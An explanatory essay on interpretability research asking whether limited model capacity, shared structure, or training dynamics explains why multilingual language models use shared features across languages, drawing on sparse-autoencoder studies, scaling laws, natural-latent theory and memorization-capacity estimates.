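# Does limited model capacity cause language models to share concepts across languages?

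## Shared features, model capacity and natural latents

A multilingual language model is a single neural network that predicts text in several languages. Developers usually don't build separate parts for each language. They train the network on a mixture of texts, and training determines how it represents the languages. Researchers often find a component in such networks that responds to the same concept in many languages. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers asked the company's model Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In all three languages, the same core features for smallness and oppositeness became active and triggered a concept of largeness, which the model then expressed in the language of the question.

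A model may use one feature for "large" across three languages because the concept is natural, meaning that the structure of the world leads any good learner to it, whatever the language of its training data. Or the model may share the feature because it lacks the capacity for three separate versions.

### Finding features inside a model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words, word fragments or single characters, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Its parameters are the numbers that are adjusted during training and stay fixed afterwards. Llama-3-8B, a model from Meta, has about eight billion of them. Training aims to lower the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. A model that always assigned the right token a probability of one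 half would have a loss of one bit per token.

Activations are the numbers that the network computes between input and prediction, and they change with every input. At each layer, each token has its own vector of activations, and each entry in that vector is a neuron. Single neurons are a poor place to look for concepts. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, cite a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Superposition is probably part of the reason. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, explain that models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so they cannot give each concept its own neuron.

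Researchers therefore look for features. A feature is a direction or unit in the activations that responds to one recognizable property of the input, and a shared feature responds to the same concept in more than one language. One tool for extracting features is the sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that rewrites an activation vector x as a sum:

x = b + f₁(x)v₁ + f₂(x)v₂ + … + ε(x)

Each v is a fixed direction that represents a candidate feature. Each f is the strength of that feature on the current input, b is a constant, and ε is the error left after the autoencoder's reconstruction. Training minimizes this error together with a penalty on feature activity, which pushes most of the f's to zero. Brinkmann and colleagues trained autoencoders with eight times as many candidate features as the vector has entries, but only a few are active at once. A person can read the passages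 that activate a feature and give it a label such as "plural noun".

A transcoder has the same two training terms as the autoencoder, but it learns to predict the output of one of the model's processing layers instead of reproducing the vector it receives. Its features can therefore stand in for that layer's computation. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) use transcoders whose features read from one layer and write to all later ones, and they link the features into a graph that runs from prompt to answer.

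Lindsey and colleagues applied this method, with 30 million features, to the "small" example in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Of the 27 features in the groups they labelled multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 were among the influential ones in all three. When they replaced the antonym features with synonym features taken from an English prompt, the model produced a synonym in French and Chinese as well. This required raising the synonym features to six times their normal strength. The shared features for saying "large" also often acted more directly on the English words than on the French or Chinese ones. The transcoder is an imperfect copy of the model, and the researchers got satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

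### Shared grammar in two models

Brinkmann and colleagues tested more systematically whether models share grammatical concepts across languages. They compared Llama-3-8B, whose training text was more than 90% English, with Aya-23-8B, which Cohere built for 23 languages. They took sentences from Universal Dependencies, a collection in which linguists have marked the grammar of each word. For each combination of language and grammatical property, such as French and gender, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the property from the activations in the model's middle layer. They also trained a sparse autoencoder on that layer, estimated how much each of the autoencoder's features contributed to each probe's prediction, and kept the 32 most influential features per probe.

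Different languages' lists of 32 features for the same property overlapped by up to 50%, measured as the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features on the lists. If each language had its own machinery for gender, the French and Hebrew lists for it would have no features in common. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 of the languages that mark grammatical gender. The overlap was similar in the two models, despite their very different training data.

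Brinkmann and colleagues then ran an ablation, switching features off to see what depends on them. They counted a feature as multilingual if it was on the list for at least two languages. Switching off all the multilingual features reduced the average performance of the Llama probes to 61%. Switching off only the most multilingual quarter reduced it to 64%, so a small set of very widely shared features accounts for most of the effect. Their abstract calls the result "near-chance", which is a little strong if chance is 50%, the expected score for guessing on a balanced two-way choice, but the probes clearly depend on shared features.

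A probe can detect information in a model that the model may not use when it generates text. Brinkmann and colleagues found that some features that mattered greatly to a probe had less effect on the model's output. They therefore also set single features to artificial values while the model translated between English, French, German and Turkish. Changing one feature was often enough to turn a present-tense translation into a past-tense one, or a masculine pronoun into a feminine one, but for some concepts it was not enough.

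The autoencoders were trained on mostly English text and reconstructed English better than Chinese, so they may have missed features that only the other languages use, which would inflate the apparent sharing. Features that look alike across languages may also function differently. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that when the values of shared features were swapped between languages in mid-computation, more similar features were not consistently more interchangeable.

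Brinkmann and colleagues suggest that models may share features across languages because one feature for plurals in all languages takes fewer parameters than a separate one for each. Their experiment does not test this explanation, because both of their models have about eight billion parameters.

### Capacity, transfer and alignment

Capacity is how much a model of a given size can store and compute, and its usual measure is the number of parameters. A standard formula relates it to the loss. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, a large study of multilingual training, write it as

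L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the effective amount of training text. E is the loss that no model can avoid, since text is partly unpredictable, and researchers fit the remaining constants to measurements. The term A/N^α is the price of limited capacity. More text does not reduce it; only a bigger model does. In the multilingual version of the formula, D combines the text in the language of interest with text in other languages, which enters with fitted weights according to how much it helps.

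Capacity here means the number of parameters unless otherwise stated, but some researchers use the word differently. In *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026), it is the number of dimensions in the vectors that represent text. *Capacity Constraints and the Multilingual Penalty for Lexical Disambiguation* (2026) distinguishes the capacity to represent meanings from the capacity for attention (the operation that brings in context) and from the size of the vocabulary. These measures don't always increase together. For example, adding layers to a network gives it more parameters but may not lengthen its vectors.

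Capacity pressure arises when the training data contain more learnable structure than the model can store separately. It depends on the data as much as on the model. A model with eight billion parameters might have plenty of capacity for a small collection of texts in one language but far too little for everything written in a hundred languages.

The curse of multilinguality is the loss of per-language performance when developers train a model of fixed size on more languages. Longpre and colleagues define it as a loss caused by limited capacity, while *Capacity Constraints and the Multilingual Penalty for Lexical Disambiguation* calls insufficient capacity a possible cause. The more cautious wording is better here because adding languages can hurt performance in other ways. For example, if the total amount of text stays the same, there is less text for each language.

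When languages share a model's parameters, training on one can improve performance in another, which is called positive transfer, or harm it, which is called interference. Longpre and colleagues measure both with one score. They take the loss that a model trained only on the target language reaches after 42 billion tokens, and measure how many tokens a bilingual model, with half its text in each language, needs to match it. If it needs 84 billion, the second language made no difference and the score is 0. At 63 billion the score is +0.5, which is positive transfer, and at 105 billion it is −0.5, which is interference.

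Transfer concerns performance, whereas cross-lingual alignment is the degree to which texts with the same meaning in different languages get similar internal representations. Hämmerl, Libovický and Fraser (2024), in *Understanding Cross-Lingual Alignment*, distinguish a weak and a strong form. Under weak alignment, the vector for "dog" is closer to the vector for French "chien" than to the vector for any other French word. Strong alignment also requires "dog" to be closer to "chien" than to other English words, such as "cat". These tests compare whole vectors, and a shared feature is only one component of a vector. A model can therefore share many features and still fail the strong test if other components mark the language and push the vectors apart. Hämmerl and colleagues use a similar point to explain why a classifier trained on English often works on French: it only has to use the part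 of the vector that holds the information relevant to the task in both languages.

The opposite of sharing is compartmentalization, in which a model learns the same structure separately for each language.

### Natural latents

The idea that some concepts are natural can't be tested without a definition of "natural". *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives one in terms of probability. A latent is a variable that a learner does not observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe.

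Their standard example is a gas at equilibrium in a closed container, divided into chunks that are far apart and each contain a great many molecules. Given the temperature, the exact state of one chunk gives no further information about the exact state of another. This condition is called mediation. The second condition, redundancy, is that measuring any single chunk gives a very precise estimate of the temperature. A variable that meets both conditions, at least approximately, is a natural latent over the chunks.

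In symbols, Λ mediates between the parts X₁, …, Xₙ of a system if

P(X₁, …, Xₙ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × … × P(Xₙ | Λ)

Λ is redundant if each part alone determines it or, in the approximate case, if the uncertainty H(Λ | Xᵢ) that remains after observing any one part is at most some small ε. A weaker version requires only that Λ be recoverable when any one part is missing, which is equivalent for a system of two parts. Mediation and redundancy are each easy to satisfy without the other. A constant is perfectly redundant but explains none of the dependence between the parts. The complete state of one chunk of gas mediates between it and a second chunk, but it isn't redundant because it includes many molecular details unrelated to the second.

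Wentworth and Lorell then consider translation between two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world. Each agent explains the connection between the parts with a latent that mediates between them, but the two latents may otherwise be entirely different. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is, exactly when hers is natural.

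Bob's latent mediates between the two parts, so all the information they have in common goes through it. Alice's latent can be recovered from either part, so it belongs to that common information, and Bob's latent must determine it. Conversely, suppose any mediating latent Bob chooses is guaranteed to determine Alice's. Bob could choose either part itself, since each trivially mediates between the two. Each part alone must therefore determine Alice's latent, which means her latent is redundant.

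Small departures from the conditions produce small errors. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin of unknown bias flipped in two batches of 1,000. The two batches nearly always have the same majority result, and knowing the first batch's majority leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the second's. The coin's bias therefore determines the majority result to within about 0.12 bits.

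An English text and a French text about the same event could be the two observables. Largeness would be part of a natural latent over them if a reader could infer it from either text and the texts had nothing in common beyond such shared meanings. Real translations will meet these conditions only roughly.

### Why the cause of sharing matters

Wentworth and Lorell point to the similar internal representations of different neural networks as a sign that minds in the same environment tend to converge on the same concepts. The 2025 update to Wentworth's research agenda, *The Plan*, proposes training networks of several designs on real-world data and looking for convergence in what they represent. A multilingual model allows a similar comparison within a single network. English and Chinese have few tokens in common, so a feature that serves both may represent something in the world rather than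 the wording. Anthropic drew a similar conclusion from the "small" example, which it called evidence for "a kind of conceptual universality".

The theorem alone does not predict shared features, though. It concerns which information a model contains, and a model with three separate features for "large" also contains the common concept, since one can compute it from the three. Wentworth and Lorell argue informally that a natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates, so they expect it to appear in systems that predict some observations from others and are "bandwidth-limited somewhere in that process". Their argument therefore also relies on a limit, although a limit on information flow differs from a limit on the number of parameters.

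This affects how far findings about one model extend to other minds. In *Why Care About Natural Latents?* Wentworth argues that to follow human values, an AI system needs internal counterparts of the concepts people use to frame those values, and that interpretability research also needs to map one mind's concepts onto another's. If human concepts are natural latents, such counterparts should exist in a wide range of capable systems, and researchers who find one in today's models can expect to find it in later ones.

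If a model shared features only because it lacked capacity, that sharing would support much less. It would still show that the languages have common structure worth exploiting, but a larger model might store each language separately, and a mind with different limits might never have merged them. *An Ontology of Representations* raises a related objection to the general claim that capable AI systems will converge on one objective model of reality. It argues that the pressures towards shared representations depend on scale and on the observer. The translation theorem is also limited here because it assumes that agents make the same predictions, and a large model predicts better than a small one. A commenter on the forum version of *Natural Latents* observed that a theorem for approximate agreement would be very powerful because it could cover agents of very unequal ability.

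The predictions of the two explanations therefore differ most clearly for larger models. If models share features between languages because their capacity is limited, extra parameters should reduce the sharing. But Anthropic reports that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

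## Why scarce parameters might make languages share

Anthropic's comparison is a problem for the capacity explanation only if scarce parameters are the sole reason for sharing and if parameters were less scarce in the larger model. Some versions of the explanation are consistent with the result.

Dufter and Schütze (2020), in *Identifying Elements Essential for BERT's Multilinguality*, proposed it for BERT, an early language model from Google. Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, took it up for newer models. Spelled out, the argument runs:

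1. Languages express much common structure.
2. A separate copy of that structure for each language costs parameters.
3. The model has too few parameters for all the copies.
4. Training finds the cheaper solution, in which the languages use one copy.
5. Therefore the model shares.

### The premises and their weak points

Few people would deny outright that text in different languages has much structure in common. French and Hindi speakers both write about rain, debts and brothers, and both languages have nouns, verbs and ways to mark the past. But the common part may be smaller, or harder to use, than it looks. Spelling, idioms and much local knowledge belong to one language, so sharing saves no parameters there. A network may also be unable to exploit the structure that languages do share. When Dufter and Schütze reversed the word order in one of two otherwise identical languages, the alignment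 between the two almost disappeared. *Capacity Constraints and the Multilingual Penalty for Lexical Disambiguation* raises a similar doubt about attention heads, calling it implausible that one head could tell word senses apart in many diverse languages, and equally implausible that a model could develop special heads for each language.

Separate copies of a concept use parameters, but it is uncertain how many sharing saves. A model that shares a concept still needs parameters to connect each language's words to the shared feature and to turn the feature back into the right words, which reduces the saving. Adding languages may also take little extra space in the vectors. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* proves that a well-aligned space needs only logarithmically more dimensions as the number of languages grows, and estimates that 7,000 languages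 may need as few as 30 extra dimensions. This doesn't settle how much sharing saves, because a well-aligned space already shares concepts, so the theorem doesn't show how much space separate copies would need. It also counts dimensions instead of parameters.

Whether a model has too few parameters depends on both the model and the data, and is hard to measure directly. The curse of multilinguality is only weak evidence of a shortage. *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026), a study of models that turn informal spelling into standard spelling, found the curse whether or not the total amount of text grew with the number of languages. It lists three possible causes: fewer effective parameters per language, less training on each language, and interference. The study uses the word "capacity" for all three, and its experiment can't separate them.

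A model that shares concepts across languages frees some capacity by doing so, and may show no sign of a shortage afterwards. The premise that capacity is scarce therefore makes most sense as a counterfactual claim that separate copies of everything for each language would not have fitted.

The weakest premise is the one about the training algorithm. Gradient descent, the standard method, changes the parameters in small steps, each meant to lower the loss on the current text. It does not compare finished solutions and pick the one that needs the fewest parameters. If the features for two languages start out separate, each may improve without the two ever merging.

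Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, trained models of up to about a billion parameters on artificial copies of English that had the same structure but no tokens in common. The models largely learned each copy separately and ended with a higher loss than a model trained on ordinary English alone. When Howe and Wingate gave matching tokens identical starting values, the extra loss disappeared. So a shared solution existed and training could reach it, but not from ordinary starting values. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, saw a similar failure at seven billion parameters, where training on a fact in one copy of English did not improve the model's answers in the other. Such a failure makes a shortage of parameters worse, because the redundant copies take up the capacity that sharing would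 have saved.

### Three strengths of the claim

The claim that limited capacity causes sharing could mean that sharing requires a shortage of parameters, that a shortage is enough to produce sharing, or only that a shortage makes sharing start earlier or go further.

If its premises hold, the numbered argument shows only that scarce parameters are sufficient to make a model share concepts across languages. To show that scarcity is also necessary, the argument would need a further premise, that a model with enough capacity for separate copies of its concepts will keep them separate. Dufter and Schütze come close to this premise when they write that a model with far more parameters than its data require should have enough capacity to handle each language separately, but that capacity alone doesn't make a model do so.

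Such a model would also have a reason to share. A shared feature is trained on text from every language, while a separate feature is trained only on text from its own. Howe and Wingate note that if a language supplies a fraction ε of the training text and the model learns it entirely separately, the model could need 1/ε times as much text to learn the same structure, or 100 times as much for a language with 1% of the text. Their calculation assumes unlimited capacity, so adding parameters does not remove this need for more text. A model of any size would predict a rare language better if it shared features, provided that training found the shared solution.

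A single model that shares concepts across languages despite having spare capacity would refute the claim that a shortage is necessary for sharing. The claim that a shortage is sufficient would be refuted by a single model that is short of capacity and does not share. Howe and Wingate's models come close to that, although their artificial languages lack the names, numerals and loanwords that many real languages have in common. Neither counterexample would necessarily refute the claim that a shortage merely helps. To test that claim, researchers have to vary capacity alone and see whether the amount or timing of sharing changes.

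### What each account predicts

The main rival to the shortage account holds that common structure is enough to produce sharing. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) presents the best-known related thesis, that different neural networks are converging on one statistical model of reality. One reason it gives is the "capacity hypothesis", which, contrary to the shortage account, links convergence to greater capacity. If a best representation exists, a larger model is more likely to be able to express it, so large models should end up alike while small ones reach different approximations. The paper also argues that networks are biased towards simple fits to the data, and that this bias gets stronger with size.

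Huh and colleagues compare separate networks, but their reasoning also applies to languages within one network. If a single feature for "large" is the simplest way to fit text in three languages, a bigger model should be more likely to learn it.

Their evidence is suggestive. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks had more similar representations. Language models that predicted text better also matched vision models better, but the match reached only 0.16 out of a maximum of 1. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) later narrowed the claim in *From Plato to Aristotle*. After calibrating the similarity measures, they found that larger models still agree more about which items are close neighbours, but that most of the increase in similarity with model size disappears on centered kernel alignment, which compares the whole pattern of similarities.

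Another account is that sharing depends on the training data and the course of training. In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) trained small networks, typically with about two million parameters, on synthetic facts in pairs of artificial languages. The networks recalled a fact almost perfectly in the language they had learned it in, but their accuracy in the other language ranged from 40% to 100%. That accuracy depended on how much the language of a sentence revealed about its content, and on how easily the network could tell the languages apart.

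The three accounts lead to different expectations:

| Change | If a shortage is necessary | If common structure is enough | If data and training path decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| More parameters, same text | Sharing falls | Sharing holds steady, or grows as the model improves | No fixed direction |
| More languages or more varied text, same parameters | Sharing rises | Sharing holds steady or rises | Depends on the text |
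| Enough parameters for every copy | Sharing vanishes | Sharing persists | Either is possible |
| Same size and same facts, different mixture or starting values | Little change | Little change | Sharing can change greatly |

If a shortage only helps, sharing should fall as the model grows but level off above zero.

Adding languages tests the capacity explanation less well than adding parameters does, because two of the explanations predict that sharing will rise with more languages. One is scarce capacity, since more languages leave fewer parameters for each. The other follows from Huh and colleagues, who argue that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. If each language counts as a task, adding languages should push a model towards a common solution even when it has plenty of capacity.

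In these predictions, "more text" means text with more to learn, since repeating the same text gives the model nothing new to store. A fall in the proportion of features shared across languages supports the shortage account only if concepts that had one feature in a smaller model have several in a larger one. Suppose the smaller model has 1,000 features, of which 400 are shared, and the larger one has 10,000, of which 3,000 are shared. The shared proportion has fallen from 40% to 30%, but the larger model may still share every concept that the smaller one did, and have used its extra features for slang and local place names.

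### Why released models are a weak test

Developers usually train larger models on more text, and often on a different mixture of languages. A model with ten times the parameters may have far more than ten times as much to store, which would leave it with less capacity for its data than the smaller model has. If scarce capacity causes sharing, the larger model should then share more. Longer training is a further complication, because Dufter and Schütze saw alignment between languages grow as training went on, as did Riemenschneider and Frank.

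Even careful experiments can vary model size and the amount of training text together. Gaber and colleagues trained models of 360 million and 7 billion parameters on English paired with another language, each on roughly the optimal amount of text for its size. For answering questions in one language, training on a fact in the other language was worth less than 2% as much as training on it in the language of the question in the small models, and 5.9% as much in the large one. The large model was also trained on much more text, so the comparison can't show whether the extra parameters or the extra text produced the small gain.

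Longpre and colleagues show how to avoid this when the outcome is loss. They trained models of 11 sizes, from 10 million to 8 billion parameters, and fitted each language's loss to a version of their formula that treats the amount of text in that language and the number of languages as separate variables. The separation matters because adding languages doesn't always reduce the text in each one. With a fixed total of 100 billion tokens, going from two languages to ten cuts each one's text from 50 billion tokens to 10 billion. If each language keeps its 50 billion, the total rises to 500 billion. To test the shortage account, researchers would need to use the same design but measure sharing instead of loss.

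The effect of capacity would still be hard to isolate, because a larger model learns more from the same text, so its size and quality increase together. Researchers could stop training the larger model when its loss equals that of the smaller one, but then the two models would differ in length of training. Isolating capacity therefore takes several comparisons.

### Compression as a route to natural latents

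The shortage account and the natural latents account may describe two parts of one process. *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* restates the conditions for a natural latent in terms of compression. A Solomonoff inductor is an idealized learner that favours the shortest programs that reproduce its data. Given several texts x₁, …, xₙ, the learner describes them with one common part Λ and a remainder φᵢ for each text, so that a computer can rebuild xᵢ from Λ and φᵢ.

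Mediation means that Λ and all the remainders together are about the shortest possible description of the whole collection. Redundancy means that, for each text, Λ and φᵢ are about the shortest description of that text alone. Suppose the collection contains an English and a French report of the same storm. Λ should include the storm's path, because repeating it for each report would make the description of both too long, but should leave out French spelling, because that would add unnecessary length to the description of the English report. If two learners each find a common part that meets both conditions, a short program can convert either common part into the other.

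Describing two texts together saves space only if they have something in common. If they are unrelated, the shortest description of the pair is about as long as the shortest descriptions of each text added together. Pressure to save space would therefore push a learner towards common structure, and a shortage of parameters could be how a model finds a natural latent.

The pressure is not enough by itself. Mediation alone would allow the learner to put everything into Λ, even French spelling. *Condensation*, an essay by Abram Demski on Sam Eisenstat's theory of concepts, warns that the shortest program for a set of data may be "an incomprehensible mess", because the mathematics of compression depends only on length.

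Eisenstat's theory scores a description by how little effort it takes to use. Demski illustrates this with an information desk where clerks keep answers in notebooks and tag each notebook with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks several questions at once, the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag, and the effort is measured by the total amount of text fetched. If the notebooks on fluid mechanics and on population dynamics both explain differential equations, a visitor who asks about both subjects makes the clerk fetch that explanation twice. Moving the explanation into its own notebook removes the duplicate. Eisenstat proved that any two nearly optimal ways of organizing the same information contain nearly equivalent concepts.

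The clerks at this desk separate out common knowledge because they fetch it often, and would do so however much shelf space they had. Similarly, a language model might benefit from a single feature for "large" even if it had enough parameters for a hundred, as long as it often had to use two languages at once, as in translation. This reason for sharing is closer to the limit on information flow in Wentworth and Lorell's informal argument than to a limit on parameters.

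A natural latent does not always exist. *A Summary of Condensation and its Relation to Natural Latents* shows that anyone who has a natural latent can construct a condensation (Eisenstat's term for such an organized description) from it. Constructing a natural latent that is recoverable from any single observation from a condensation also requires that almost no information be common to only some of the observations. Real languages do not meet this condition. French and Spanish nouns have grammatical gender, often the same one, and English nouns do not. A latent recoverable from any one of the three languages would have to omit gender, so it would not explain everything that French and Spanish have in common. Describing these languages requires some features that all three use and others that only French and Spanish use.

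### Four combinations of common structure and shortage

A model may or may not have a common latent, whether or not it is short of parameters, so four combinations are possible. None of the works above sets them out, so what follows is inference from the definitions.

A small model trained on a lot of English, French and German will see "water", "eau" and "Wasser" in similar sentences, about something that people drink, that freezes and that puts out fires. The three words have a common latent, and the model is short of capacity. Using one feature for all three saves parameters and loses almost nothing, so if training finds that solution, the model will share a natural concept across the languages. Both explanations predict this, so we can't decide between them by finding such a feature.

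Suppose that a very large model trains on a modest amount of text. "Seven", "sept" and "sieben" have a common latent, but the model has capacity for three separate features. It should develop all three if sharing requires a shortage of capacity, but only one if common structure is enough. The translation theorem allows either outcome. Experiments with spare capacity are therefore the most informative for choosing between the explanations.

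A shortage of parameters could also produce false sharing, where a model uses one feature for words that have no natural latent in common. "Gift" means a present in English and poison in German, but a model with too few parameters might use one feature for both, making some predictions worse but freeing parameters for other uses. A researcher who saw the feature respond in both languages could mistake it for a shared concept. *Capacity Constraints and the Multilingual Penalty for Lexical Disambiguation* reports a related problem within single languages: multilingual models can be worse than monolingual ones at telling apart the senses of an ambiguous word. One possible reason it gives is that the model has to fit more languages into the same number of dimensions, which could crowd each language's words into a narrower range of directions. Adding parameters is one way to tell false sharing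 from real sharing. If the feature for "gift" then splits in two while the feature for "water" stays whole, the shortage explains why the model merged the meanings of "gift", but the model must still share "water" for some other reason.

Finally, a large model with spare capacity may process the word "chat", which means a cat in French and a conversation in English. The two meanings have no common latent and the model doesn't need to save parameters, so both explanations predict separate features. If the model used a single feature for both meanings, the likely cause would be the training data or the path of training. Both words may enter the model as the same token, with the same initial vector, so later layers have to use the surrounding words to separate the meanings. A model trained on very little French might not have learned to do that, however many parameters it had.

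## How much capacity an extra language needs in theory

To judge whether a model is short of capacity, researchers need to know how much information each parameter can store. They estimate this by training models on data without patterns. A model can't generalize from such data, so it can predict them better than chance only by memorizing them.

### Bits per parameter

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small transformers (the standard design for language models) on random sequences of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token takes 11 bits to specify, because 2¹¹ = 2,048, so a sequence contains 704 bits. They measured memorization as the number of bits saved by using the trained model's predictions to write down the whole dataset. As they added sequences, the amount memorized rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per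 parameter. A model with a million parameters can therefore memorize roughly 5,100 such sequences, however many it is trained on.

This capacity estimate is a lower bound, because gradient descent may miss a more efficient way to store the data. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the estimate only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured stored facts instead of random tokens. They generated biographies of invented people, with birth dates, universities and employers. Models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, but only about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with seven billion parameters can store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined.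 *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) summarizes recent work as similarly showing that capacity grows in proportion to the number of parameters, at a few bits each.

If a model stores a separate copy of a fact for each language, it learns each copy only from the text in that language. When a fact appears 1,000 times, spread evenly over ten languages, each copy gets only 100 repetitions, so the model would probably store the ten copies less efficiently than a single shared one.

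### What happens when storage fills

Morris and colleagues repeated their experiment with real text, which does have patterns. With small datasets, the models memorized individual passages. Once the dataset was too large for a model's capacity, the model memorized less about individual passages and began to predict new text better. Morris and colleagues mention the theory that this happens because a model that can no longer memorize each passage is "forced to share information between datapoints to save capacity". This is the same explanation as the shortage account, but applied to passages instead of languages.

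But a model can find common structure well before its storage is full. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained small transformers on half of all possible division problems in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock. The models could memorize the answers or learn the general rule. Some models with enough capacity to memorize every answer did so first and learned the rule later, a delay known as grokking. But smaller models learned the rule immediately, even when their estimated capacity was well above what memorization required, which suggests that a shortage of capacity is not the only thing that makes models generalize.

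Song and Ye explain this as a race between memorizing the answers and learning the rule. To time memorization alone, they trained the same models on random answers. Memorization took longer when the data filled more of a model's capacity. A small model therefore tends to learn the rule before it has finished memorizing, while a large one memorizes first. Having fewer parameters favoured the general solution in these experiments by slowing memorization, though the larger models often found the rule too. This fits the weakest version of the capacity explanation, in which a shortage of capacity only makes sharing start earlier. Modular division is only loosely comparable to language, however, because one rule gives every answer in modular division and no rule turns all of French into Chinese.

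### The saving from one shared copy

An example with invented numbers shows how much a model could save by sharing. Suppose that a model learns 100,000 concepts, that its knowledge about each one takes 1,000 bits, and that linking a word in one language to a concept takes 50 bits. About 17 bits are enough to pick out one concept from 100,000, so 50 leaves some room for details of how the word is used. For L languages, the model needs:

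separate storage = L × 100,000 × 1,000 bits

shared storage = 100,000 × 1,000 + L × 100,000 × 50 bits

| Languages | Separate (million bits) | Shared (million bits) | Saving from sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 105 | −5% |
| 2 | 200 | 110 | 45% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 150 | 85% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 600 | 94% |

With one language, the shared design takes slightly more capacity, because the model stores links that it doesn't need. With two, it saves almost half. Each further language takes 100 million bits if the model stores it separately, but only 5 million if the model shares concepts, so the advantage of sharing grows with the number of languages.

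At 2 bits per parameter, 100 languages would take five billion parameters with separate storage and 300 million with shared storage. A model with one billion parameters could hold 20 languages stored separately or 380 with shared storage. If models shared concepts only when they ran short of capacity, this model should keep its languages separate up to about the 20th and begin to share after that.

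The saving depends heavily on how much of the knowledge is common to all languages. If 400 of the 1,000 bits per concept were specific to each language, such as connotations, idioms and local facts, sharing would save 25% for two languages and about 54% for 100. The saving would grow with the number of languages but never exceed 55%.

### A theorem about dimensions

A model also has to represent its concepts in vectors of a fixed length. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure*, by Niyati Bafna and colleagues, presents a theorem about how many dimensions these vectors need.

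The proof starts from a good reference space, in which each concept c has a vector z_c of length 1. It measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. For vectors of length 1, this equals their inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries. The multilingual space must meet three conditions:

- Each language has the same similarity rankings as the reference space. If "cat" is closer to "dog" than to "bark", then German "Katze" must be closer to "Hund" than to "bellen".
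- Cross-lingual alignment is strong: a word is closer to its translations than to any other concept in any language.
- Any two points remain distinguishable, which means that their cosine stays below a fixed limit smaller than 1.

Without the last condition, all the translations of a word could occupy the same point, and extra languages would need no additional dimensions.

Bafna and colleagues construct a suitable space by giving each language ℓ a vector u_ℓ and attaching it to the end of the concept vector. In the simplest case, the language vectors also have length 1, and the combined vector is

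x(c, ℓ) = (z_c, u_ℓ) / √2

Dividing by √2 brings the length back to 1. The inner product of two combined vectors is then the average of a concept part and a language part:

x(c, ℓ) · x(d, m) = (z_c · z_d + u_ℓ · u_m) / 2

Within one language, the language part is always 1, so the similarity is (z_c · z_d + 1) / 2. It increases with the similarity in the reference space, so the rankings stay the same.

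For the other two conditions, suppose that different concepts in the reference space have a cosine below 0.9. The language part is at most 1, so "dog" has a similarity below (0.9 + 1) / 2 = 0.95 to every other concept in every language. "Dog" and "chien" have the same concept vector, so their similarity is (1 + u_ℓ · u_m) / 2. If the vectors for English and French have a cosine above 0.9 and no higher than 0.99, this similarity is above 0.95 and at most 0.995, which keeps the two words distinguishable.

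We still need to fit in one vector per language, with all the cosines between 0.9 and 0.99. The vectors are points on a sphere that must all lie within one small patch without getting too close to each other. In the proof's bound for these cosines, each extra dimension multiplies the number of points that fit by about 1.6. The number of dimensions needed therefore grows only with log L, where L is the number of languages. Doubling the number of languages takes about one and a half more dimensions.

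No other arrangement lets the number of dimensions grow more slowly than the logarithm of the number of languages. The translations of a single concept are points on a sphere that must stay a minimum distance apart, and the number of such points can grow at most exponentially with the number of dimensions.

Bafna and colleagues show that 7,000 languages fit into 30 extra dimensions. They give all the language vectors one large component in common, which keeps them similar, and choose the other 29 components at random. The chance that a given pair comes out too similar or too different is about 3 in 100 million. There are about 24.5 million pairs, so the chance that at least one pair fails is at most 82%. Because this is below 100%, some arrangement must work for every pair. Thirty dimensions is very little for a language model. The vectors in GPT-2 XL, which Morris and colleagues used, have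 1,600 dimensions.

### From the theorem to trained models

The theorem proves that a good arrangement exists, but training may not find it. Bafna and colleagues trained small four-layer models on up to 100 languages, keeping the number of dimensions fixed. Their eight setups differed in whether the total amount of text grew with the number of languages, whether each language got an equal share, and whether they tested all the languages or only the ten with the most text. They checked whether each text had the same neighbours as in a strong English model, how well the model predicted missing words, and whether translations were closest to each other.

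In four of the setups, all of these measures got worse as the number of languages grew. In the other four, where the tested languages generally kept most of their text, at least one measure stayed stable or improved. This suggests that a shortage of text caused much of the decline, although the researchers did not vary model size.

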